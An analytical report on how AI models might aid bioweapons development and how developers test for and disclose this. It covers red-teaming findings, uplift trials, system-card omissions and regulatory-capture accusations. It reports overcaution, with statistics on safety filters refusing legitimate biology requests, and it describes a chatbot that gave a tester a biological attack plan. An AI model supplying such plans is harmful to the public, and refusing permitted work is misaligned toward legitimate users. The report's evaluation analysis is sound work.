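Some of the strongest warnings come from biologists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT co-founded SecureBio and has worked with Anthropic on evaluations, according to a disclosure in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025). David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist with long experience of biosecurity policy, has also given warnings. At RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that relying on tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. His case shows what a determined person can learn alone, but Ouagrham-Gormley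 could fairly answer that living organisms are much less predictable than chemicals.

Several leading sceptics work on AI. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* was written mostly by AI or AI policy researchers, some of them at the AI companies Cohere and Mistral. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera, who writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, makes much the same case as Ouagrham-Gormley but adds that automated laboratories could eventually erode the barrier. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that the article exaggerated how delicate most of the work is.

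The two sides also engage with each other's work. Righetti interviewed experts across the field and thanks Ouagrham-Gormley for contributing to the thinking behind the report, and Vogel was one of its reviewers. David Manheim, who has long worked on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. He also said he would remove material on the microbiology of infectious diseases from models' training data.

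The two groups agree most about physical controls. Manheim and Batalis both favour closing basic gaps in biosecurity, and Transformer calls screening DNA orders a good place to start. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues also expected such screening to help. Ouagrham-Gormley would strengthen export controls and add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and Mauroni would spend more on laboratory security. Unlike these measures, restrictions on the models depend on knowing how much chatbots help. Ouagrham-Gormley wants any regulation of the models to rest on evidence of what scientists can actually do with AI, while Righetti's report calls for targeted safeguards if a model passes capability tests like the two in the scenario.

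## Can findings be checked when the details are withheld?

Outsiders can check only part of a finding when its authors withhold details, and how much depends on which details are missing. To repeat a test of whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons, another team would need the questions, the model's answers and the scoring key. For the most worrying tasks, together these would amount to instructions with the mistakes marked. Biosecurity researchers call this an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published.

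Researchers and developers commonly withhold seven kinds of detail, and each omission leaves a different doubt.

| Detail withheld | What a reader can't check |
|---|---|
| Biological agent and attack scenario | Whether the test covered the steps that matter most |
| Questions or tasks | How hard they were, and whether the answers were easy to find online |
| Conversations with the model | Whether its advice was correct, and whether the expert or the model supplied the key ideas |
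| Scoring rules | Whether a higher score means more useful help |
| Prompts and tools used to get the best results | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak effort |
| Names of the experts | Whether they were qualified and independent |
| Name of the model or developer | Whether the finding applies to a product people still use |

The first three could clearly help an attacker. The case for withholding the other four is usually weaker, and most of the dispute is about those four.

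### What Anthropic said in 2023

In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic claimed that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. The claims came from six months of work, including more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. The models tested, now long superseded, sometimes gave accurate and detailed answers at an expert level, though this was infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas studied. Anthropic thought both effects were probably small at the time but feared they could become real risks within two to three years.

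Anthropic published these conclusions and a general account of its method. It had developed quantitative tests but published no scores, questions or answers, and it didn't name the experts or say how many there were. It called the details "highly sensitive" and said it was briefing governments and other AI companies on them.

The citation audit of the same year, *Propaganda or Science*, objected that the public couldn't see the data. It asked whether the experts had also spent 150 hours searching the internet, whether the advantage would remain if the bad actor had textbooks and journal subscriptions, and what Anthropic meant by a "small" effect.

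Anthropic's comparison with the internet was probably the experts' judgement and not a measured difference. Its statement listed measuring how much a model speeds someone up compared with a search engine as future research, and called this "a very important experiment". Anthropic could have said directly that the comparison was a judgement. It could also have given the number of experts and the share of answers they judged accurate without describing any tasks.

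Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* says the company had released other red-teaming data, including one dataset that was downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. Anthropic also ran small controlled studies later. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk*, from March 2025, reports that its newest model at the time gave novices "some amount of uplift" in these studies, but even the best plan written with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

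By August 2026, Anthropic was saying in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor significant uplift. This fits the company's 2023 forecast, but it is Anthropic's assessment of its own model. The forecast also didn't specify what result would have proved it wrong. The public trials of mid-2025 models support the forecast for computer-based tasks but are inconclusive for laboratory work.

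### Contracts that bind testers

Confidentiality agreements can keep details of a finding secret even when those details aren't dangerous. In *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The New York Times, 2026), the microbiologist David Relman describes testing an unreleased chatbot for an AI company in the summer of 2025. The chatbot gave him a plan for a biological attack that included things he hadn't thought to ask about. The company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. He has not named the company or the chatbot because he signed a confidentiality agreement.

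Relman also asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen, which protects the public. Withholding the model's name mainly protects the company. If readers knew which model he had tested, they could check whether the developer's published results mention the problem and ask whether the added safeguards worked. The company could also give its side. Without the name, no outsider can judge whether Relman or the company is right about the safeguards.

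Kevin Esvelt gave the same newspaper transcripts of chats with models he could name. The newspaper showed them to seven outside experts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Readers still can't settle the dispute themselves, but they know who disagrees about which product.

A tester who finds a weakness shouldn't announce it before the developer can fix it, but that only justifies withholding the details temporarily. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, suggests that details of a specific weakness could circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. The brief also favours naming the model tested if it is already available to the public. It doesn't govern testers' contracts, but its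 reasoning would support naming the model in Relman's test, which is now more than a year old, if that model has since gone on sale.

Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement*, told a US Senate forum that Gryphon Scientific, an outside consultancy, had been red-teaming models and running controlled experiments with developers since February 2023. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard record of the conditions of an audit. Without revealing any findings, such a record could show whether the testers were free to publish.

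### What two reviews found missing

In June 2025 Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers' biological tests for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Four of the developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not said whether they had run any. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models but gave no quantitative results, an omission that Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also records. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and outsiders could examine the most common benchmarks. Ho and Berg concluded that they could do little more than trust the companies about most of the remaining tests.

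One example is the attack-planning trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic treated a fivefold gain over people with only the internet as its sign of significant additional risk. The internet group scored 25%, so a fivefold gain would require a score of 125%. If the highest possible score was 100%, no model could have reached the threshold, because even perfect plans would have been only a fourfold gain. Anthropic measured a gain of 2.53 times, which corresponds to a score of about 63%. Anthropic didn't publish the highest possible score, and without it readers can't tell whether that result is far from the danger level or fairly close to it.

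Ho and Berg doubted that information hazards were "the full story" behind the missing details, because some of them, such as the range of a scoring scale, couldn't help anyone build a weapon. It also seemed harmless to them to disclose who had done the red-teaming and whether the testers had tried hard enough to get the best out of the model. They criticised Anthropic in the most detail, although it had disclosed the most, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no clear thresholds for individual tests that anyone could criticise. Ho and Berg still thought that Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards, since the available tests couldn't rule the danger out.

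In October, a more systematic audit, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a list of 28 things that readers need to know. The list came from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), published two months earlier. None of the three developers gave an example question, a full account of how they had prompted and equipped the model, or a clear statement of what results would have changed their conclusions.

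Two other omissions changed what readers could learn. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio used the stricter format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. After Reed and colleagues added the missing human scores, the model was above the experts on three of six tests and possibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version, which flatters the model.)

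The audit has its own limits. It covers three reports from spring 2025, which the companies wrote before the list existed. All of the auditors had helped write the list. The audit also leaves out red-teaming and uplift trials, where secrecy matters most. The auditors had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### What a 2026 system card leaves out

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model at release. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are the same model without and with safeguards respectively, contains much more biological detail than the company's 2023 statement. But for some tests the card gives the scoring without the tasks, and it includes a human comparison for only some of the results.

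| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Material withheld | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Scenarios and conversations | No group without the model |
| Two long virology tasks | Full tasks | None given; scores of 0.81 and 0.87 against a mark of 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Most questions | 0.58, against 0.221 for experts |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | Full tasks | None given |
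| Designing RNA sequences | Test data | 57 people |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | Test data | None; Anthropic compares the model with specialised software |

Anthropic decided that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but said that its automated tests were not enough to settle the question. It therefore also relied on red-teaming, the part of the evidence that outsiders can check least. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero. Without seeing the conversations, readers can't tell whether the third expert asked harder questions, got worse answers or used the scale differently.

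These omissions matter more when the decision is close. In June 2026, Anthropic called the same decision about an earlier model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than for the models before it.

Even partial disclosure lets outsiders raise specific objections. Anthropic reported that people had two to three hours for the RNA task, while the model had two hours of computer use and a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that models process). From those limits, and without needing the sequences, an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If that is right, the comparison understates what the model can do.

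### The case for withholding

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks and conversations themselves, because publication can't be undone and nobody knows in advance which detail a particular attacker lacks. Esvelt wants more public scrutiny of AI companies, but he withheld some of his chats because he thought they were too dangerous to share. He and other scientists worry that even news reports could guide an attacker.

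A result can also do harm without containing any technical information, by drawing attention to a poorly protected model or to a step where AI is useful. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an attention hazard. Keeping test questions secret also helps keep the tests valid, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer them correctly from memory.

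The Frontier Model Forum proposes three levels of disclosure. Developers would publish the research question, the participants' expertise, the main findings, the study's limitations and one example question with the dangerous parts removed. They would share full attack scenarios and detailed methods only with trusted experts and agencies, and keep specific weaknesses private. The Forum represents companies whose claims are in question, so it has an interest in the answer. But its proposal doesn't justify most of the omissions of harmless details that Ho and Berg found.

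The brief's proposal would also make alarming results harder to check than reassuring ones. Some experts consulted for the brief want developers to disclose more when they say a model lacks a dangerous ability. But under the brief, researchers who find that a model has the ability may publish little beyond an overall risk level. This is sensible for each result separately, but the public would often have to take the most serious warnings on trust.

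Companies may withhold details for commercial reasons as well as security. The Forum's brief allows them to protect proprietary test materials, and Reed and colleagues suggest that some prompting methods may be commercially valuable. Readers can't tell which reason applies unless the developer explains each omission. It helps to at least show that something is missing, as Anthropic's February 2026 risk report does by listing one appendix as redacted.

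### Partial remedies

Researchers can describe harmless stand-in tasks openly, so readers know what participants had to do. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 used a harmless virus, so Hong and colleagues could report how many people completed each step. As a stand-in for planning work, Anthropic had teams design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general biologists who also had the model. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it that way. A harmless task doesn't make up for a missing control group, and readers still have to judge whether the result would carry over to dangerous work.

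Pre-registration, which means recording the planned analysis before the results are in, removes the suspicion that researchers chose a convenient outcome or threshold afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial left room for that suspicion. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example for a secret test, in which the developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, and that a higher score would call for more testing. Readers can then check the conclusion against the plan without seeing any questions, although they can't tell whether 60% was a sensible threshold.

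When developers publish their scoring rules, readers can tell what a score means even if the tasks stay private. Anthropic's biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift. On the published scale, a 2 means specific, usable information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Readers can debate whether that is dangerous, but they can't check whether the experts rated the answers correctly. A censored sample question, like the one OpenAI published with its GPT-4 trial, gives readers some idea of how difficult the tasks are.

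Vetted reviewers who are given access to the private material can check whether it supports the public conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from AI systems that automate research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it considered evidence including five passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each point where its conclusions depend on private evidence.

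That review didn't cover biology, but the method would transfer easily. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers show the withheld details of biological tests to an independent body, which would publicly confirm what it checked. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report does cover biological weapons. According to thezvi's newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that oversees Anthropic had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

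Testing by government institutes reduces the worry that a company is assessing its own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes biological red-teaming with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the company published the results itself. The UK's AI institute published its own independent evaluation of five models in May 2024 but didn't name them, so readers couldn't tell which products the results described.

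## Are developers' bioweapon warnings marketing or a bid for favourable regulation?

AI developers can benefit from bioweapon warnings through both marketing and favourable regulation, but nobody has shown that either motive explains the warnings. Most of the evidence critics cite would look much the same if the companies were sincerely worried. The two main disputed decisions, both from 2025, are Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's "High" biological rating for ChatGPT Agent. Both were precautionary, meaning that the company treated its model as dangerous because its tests couldn't rule the danger out.

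### Two different charges

Critics who call the warnings marketing argue that they also advertise the model, because customers and investors may conclude that a model good enough to help someone build a weapon is worth paying for. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology "to gin up investor interest".

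Critics who allege regulatory capture say the warnings lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and their rivals, above all the makers of open-weight models, can't. Ng has made this charge too. According to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were creating fear because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". In a statement to the US Senate, he wrote that some people who spread such fears were sincere, but that large companies had an interest in "hyping up fear to create regulations".

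In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture, according to Futurism.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the best-known version of this accusation. He wrote on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

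Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, not to a biology study, as Lee (2025) explains in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rejected it, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. LeCun repeated his own charge against Anthropic in response to a report on a cyberattack, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. These accusations therefore concern the company's warnings in general, and applying them to biology still requires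 looking at the biological evidence.

In 2026 the marketing charge shifted from attracting customers to attracting stock-market investors. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that both companies had called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed for stock listings within the same fortnight in June. In September, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain, in a report that ABC News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, raised a third charge, distraction, telling the agency that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from present harms, such as military uses of AI.

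*Anthropic's Wet Lab Raises Questions as AI Safety Warnings Mount* (Eastman, 2026) discussed the company's biology laboratory alongside its plans to go public. The epidemiologist Jetelina asked in Portside whether the September warnings were a ploy to raise the companies' valuations, and guessed that the truth was "somewhere in the middle".

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included filters that block dangerous exchanges about biology and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic meant them for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them.

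In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require" the protections. Its policy called for the stricter level unless it could establish that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold. In the longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had decided to prepare the protections after its previous model, before it had determined whether the next one would need them, and that it might later switch them off.

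Anthropic published results from several tests, along with the marks it had set for them.

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-planning trial | 2.53 times the internet group's score | Acceptable at 2.8 or less, significant added risk at 5 or more |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.83 and 0.72 | Reassuring below 0.50, concerning above 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Above the expert average | The expert average, 22.1% |
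| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | No complete success | One complete success |
| Four sets of general laboratory questions | Level with people or better on three | All four |

Opus 4 passed the mark on the Virology Capabilities Test and on one of the two long tasks. Its predecessor had also outscored the experts on the virology test and did slightly better than Opus 4 on the weapons knowledge questions. Outside experts who questioned Opus 4 reported substantially more risk at some stages of making a weapon, but they also found that it made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

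The planning trial is the hardest result to reconcile with a warning, because its ratio of 2.53 is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable. Anthropic said the result was too close to rule the danger out, which was reasonable for so small a trial. The ratio compares average scores of 63% and 25%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% margins, it runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. Either way, the interval includes 2.8 and excludes 5. But every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so the trial was far from showing that the model could enable a novice to build a working weapon.

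Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was more vivid in an interview with TIME. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes him saying about an attempt to make a pandemic virus, "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Kaplan also said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Both remarks are consistent with the test results, but the first is much easier to remember.

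The Stack, a technology news site, said a close reading of the evidence suggested that the risks remained low, and that a cynic might wonder about the "marketing utility of such warnings". It was right that the results were mixed, but some of the reassuring passages it quoted came from tests of whether AI could help design or alter pathogens, which Anthropic used to assess a higher level of danger. Those tests are weak evidence about whether AI could help a novice make a known biological agent.

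Ho and Berg found the decision largely justified despite the thin evidence. They saw the opposite incentive, since a developer that finds less danger can avoid the trouble and expense of extra safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* attacked the company for doing too little, because it had promised to define the next safety level before releasing a model at the current one and had not publicly done so.

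In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025), Anthropic denied any aim of "alarmism", described the danger as unlikely but severe, and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk. It also disclosed that a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people, had found no sign of uplift. A company that only wanted to advertise a dangerous model would have had little reason to mention this. But Anthropic also saw cause for concern in the trial, because everyone had done surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than people thought. The trial was too small, and its procedures too basic, to support much of a conclusion either way.

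### ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological capability, meaning that it could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". It reasoned that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the rating, and that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it.

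A month before the announcement, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level, according to *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025).

The published test results were mixed here too. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. It beat them at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but still scored below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, and it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio found that it did about as well as o3 where searching didn't help much.

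Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards. They scored its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could help people considerably, particularly graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. This evidence supports OpenAI's rating only indirectly, because OpenAI had defined the rating in terms of novices and none of these tests compared novices with and without the model.

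Like Kaplan, OpenAI's staff were firmer in public than their company's own report. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous weapons development*, quotes Boaz Barak, a member of the technical staff, as writing that "the risk is very real". Barak said models no longer gave people only what they could find by searching, but that OpenAI couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm. The later trial by Zhang and colleagues supports his claim about searching, at least for biology problems on a computer, but it doesn't show that any novice could have caused severe harm.

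The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, praised the decision and called this kind of precaution "essential" in *Risky Business*. A more sceptical commentary, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had met its own security standard for a model rated High. If a company could claim to meet such a standard without doing so, it could gain publicity without doing the security work.

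OpenAI soon gave GPT-5 the same rating in nearly the same words. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* extended the rating to the company's Instant line. Any advertising value the rating had in 2025 must have fallen as more models received it, because it no longer distinguishes one product from another.

### What the safeguards cost

The companies' most direct answer to the marketing charge is that their safeguards have drawbacks for their own business. Anthropic reported that its filters required a "moderate" amount of extra computing and that blocking some legitimate work was "inevitable". It offered vetted organisations exemptions from some of the filters. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic didn't want to affect customers and was trying to block only the most dangerous uses.

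Legitimate users have complained about Anthropic's approach to biology. In June 2026, an anonymous biologist writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* called it "a confused mixture of ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering". The biologist objected that Anthropic made strong claims about biological risk while giving the public poor evidence that its models were any good at biology, and that this could lead to government overreach and slower science. This complaint is about the warnings' effects, and it could be right even if Anthropic is sincere.

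Even with an accurate filter, most refusals affect harmless people, because very few users are dangerous. In SecureBio's test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests and answered 99% of safe ones. At those rates, a model that received a million safe biology requests and 100 dangerous ones would refuse 10,000 of the safe requests and 66 of the dangerous ones, so more than 99% of its refusals would affect legitimate users. These request counts are invented, and real ones could differ a lot. Some high-risk requests also come from researchers with good reasons for asking, so even a filter that never misjudged a request's content would block some useful work.

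Whether the filters are worth losing some legitimate users depends on how much harm the blocked requests would have done, which takes the argument back to uplift and baseline risk. The loss of those users is only moderately persuasive evidence about motive, because Anthropic's filters at first covered only biological weapons, a subject that accounts for a small part of Claude's use. A company might accept losing a few biologists to gain a reputation for responsibility, which also helps to sell a product.

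### Warnings from outside the companies

Scott Alexander, who often blogs about AI, thinks the charges are "clearly false". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he argues that researchers without ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

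The survey and the 2013 discussion are good evidence that the leaders did not invent their fears for a stock listing. They are weaker evidence about biology, because both concerned AI in general. Outside support for the fears about biology comes from people such as Relman, who found his client's safeguards insufficient, and from the biosecurity experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues, who expected better models to raise the risk. A long-held belief also doesn't explain why a company publicises it in a particular week or in particularly strong terms.

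### Rules for everyone, costs for some

Anthropic and OpenAI also reply that they have asked for rules that would bind them. The Associated Press reported that both companies' chief executives have called for independent testing before release. In June 2026, leading AI executives wrote to the US Congress asking for more safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the signers included Alexandr Wang of Meta, the company whose open-weight models LeCun had defended for years.

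A company that sincerely believed its warnings and one that wanted to burden its rivals could both ask for a rule that covers everyone. A hypothetical test costing $10 million per model would have been 0.5% of the $2 billion a year that Claude was bringing in by May 2025, but it might exceed a small competitor's whole budget.

If the law required every model above some level of biological skill to have ASL-3-style filters that users can't remove, Anthropic could comply but open-weight developers could not. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* noted in 2023 that people had already repeatedly cited the danger of bioweapons as a reason for caution about open-source AI. After Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* started from the company's inability to rule out the risk and asked when developers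 should withhold a model's weights.

Anthropic denies that it wants to shut out these competitors. In a 2026 statement, it wrote that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". This answers the accusation that it wants a ban, but not the worry about looser rules that only closed models can satisfy. LeCun argues that such limits keep knowledge from people. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", he said in Paris in 2026, according to TechCentral.ie.

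### Which observations separate the motives?

Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation.

| Observation | Marketing | Regulatory capture | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings close to launches and stock listings | Expected | Possible | Possible |
| Calls for rules that also cover the company | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| Filters that turn away some paying biologists | Not expected, unless the losses are small | Possible | Expected |
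| Publishing a trial that found no uplift | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |
| Similar warnings before the company existed | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

The timing of the warnings is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks, because Anthropic warns often enough that some warnings will come just before a major business event. Amodei warned Congress about biological misuse in July 2023, and Anthropic published warnings in May and September 2025 and signed the letter of June 2026. In September 2026 it announced that it had blocked accounts whose activity could have supported weapons work (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*).

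The accusers argue mostly from incentives and timing, which are not enough to distinguish a cynical company from a sincere one that also benefits from its warnings. Better evidence of marketing would be sales staff using a danger rating to win contracts, or a company making bolder claims to investors than in its system cards. Kaplan's and Barak's remarks come closest, since both were stronger than the accompanying reports, though both men included the main caveat. Better evidence of regulatory capture would be a company backing rules that fell on its rivals while opposing equally protective rules that fell on itself.

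### Why a motive would not settle the facts

Proof of a selfish motive would make a developer's warning less informative, but wouldn't show that it was false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that its developer would issue a warning 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't. A warning should raise the estimate to about 53%. If the developer likes publicity and would warn 60% of the time about a harmless model, the same warning should raise the estimate only to about 27%. If it would warn just as often either way, the estimate should stay at 20%. It shouldn't fall below that, because a developer's bias doesn't turn its warning into evidence of safety.

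Precaution weakens a warning as evidence of danger, just as bias does. Even an honest company will warn about many models that turn out to be harmless if it warns whenever it can't rule out a danger. The "High" and "ASL-3" labels were therefore weaker evidence of danger in 2025 than they sounded.

A developer's motive matters most when outsiders have to take its claims on trust, such as when unnamed experts judge conversations nobody else can read. It matters much less when others can check the claims. For example, Anthropic didn't write the Virology Capabilities Test, and Zhang and colleagues measured the gain among novices independently of any developer's announcement.

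The accusers also have interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, LeCun worked for a company that gave away its model weights and now runs an AI company, and Ng has long supported open models. These interests don't disprove their charges, just as a stock listing doesn't disprove Anthropic's test results.

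## Have developers understated what their tests found?

Developers have sometimes published safety results late, and OpenAI has drawn a firmer conclusion from weak tests than they could support. Unnamed sources told a newspaper that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating a few months after release. This allegation is more serious, but it is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI published at the time.

| Form of understatement | Allegation | Evidence |
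|---|---|---|
| Mild summary of a worrying number | Marcus on OpenAI's GPT-4 trial | Strong on the wording, weak on how dangerous the model was |
| Test too weak to support a claim of low risk | Righetti on OpenAI's o1-preview | Strong, because the results are public |
| Late or missing report | Critics of OpenAI, Google and xAI | Strong, because the dates are public |
| Rating lowered without explanation | The Wall Street Journal on GPT-5 | Unconfirmed |

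An understated summary does the least harm when the results are published with it. OpenAI called GPT-4's effect "at most a mild uplift", but it also published the scores, so Marcus could dispute the phrase. Readers cannot check a developer's claims this way when it has not published a report.

### What OpenAI's tests of o1 could show

The clearest example of a weak test dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and rated its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as medium. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could not have released a model rated high until extra safeguards had lowered the risk. OpenAI said the risk was no higher than medium because making a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills, which the model couldn't replace.

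Later that year, Luca Righetti questioned this reasoning in the essay *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. OpenAI had no results from a laboratory study, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti argued that such tests can rule out a danger only if they are clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and the model clearly fails them.

The model did at least as well as experts on a test of fixing laboratory protocols. It also scored well on a test of tacit knowledge, but OpenAI gave no human scores for comparison. It did worse than experts on a test of DNA cloning, but the experts had tools that the model lacked.

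Righetti correctly argued that these results didn't support OpenAI's reassurance, though he didn't claim that o1-preview was dangerous. The reassurance may still have been accurate, since much stronger models gave novices no clear advantage in the mid-2025 laboratory trial, but OpenAI didn't have that evidence in 2024.

OpenAI has since fixed some of these problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company rewrote 108 of the protocol questions to require short answers and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates. Every model scored below the median scientist. The new version is harder and more realistic, as OpenAI says, but a low score on it is less reassuring than a low score on the old one would have been, because a model can fail a harder test and still give a novice useful help.

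### Late and missing reports

By April 2025, critics were accusing OpenAI of failing to publish timely reports on its safety tests, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). One delayed report concerned biology. OpenAI began selling access to deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025, but did not publish the tool's system card until 25 February. The card warned that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

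Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. Critics complained that the card included little about dangerous capabilities. Google then published a fuller report, but it was the one in which Reed and colleagues later found no human scores for comparison. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a transparency pledge it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

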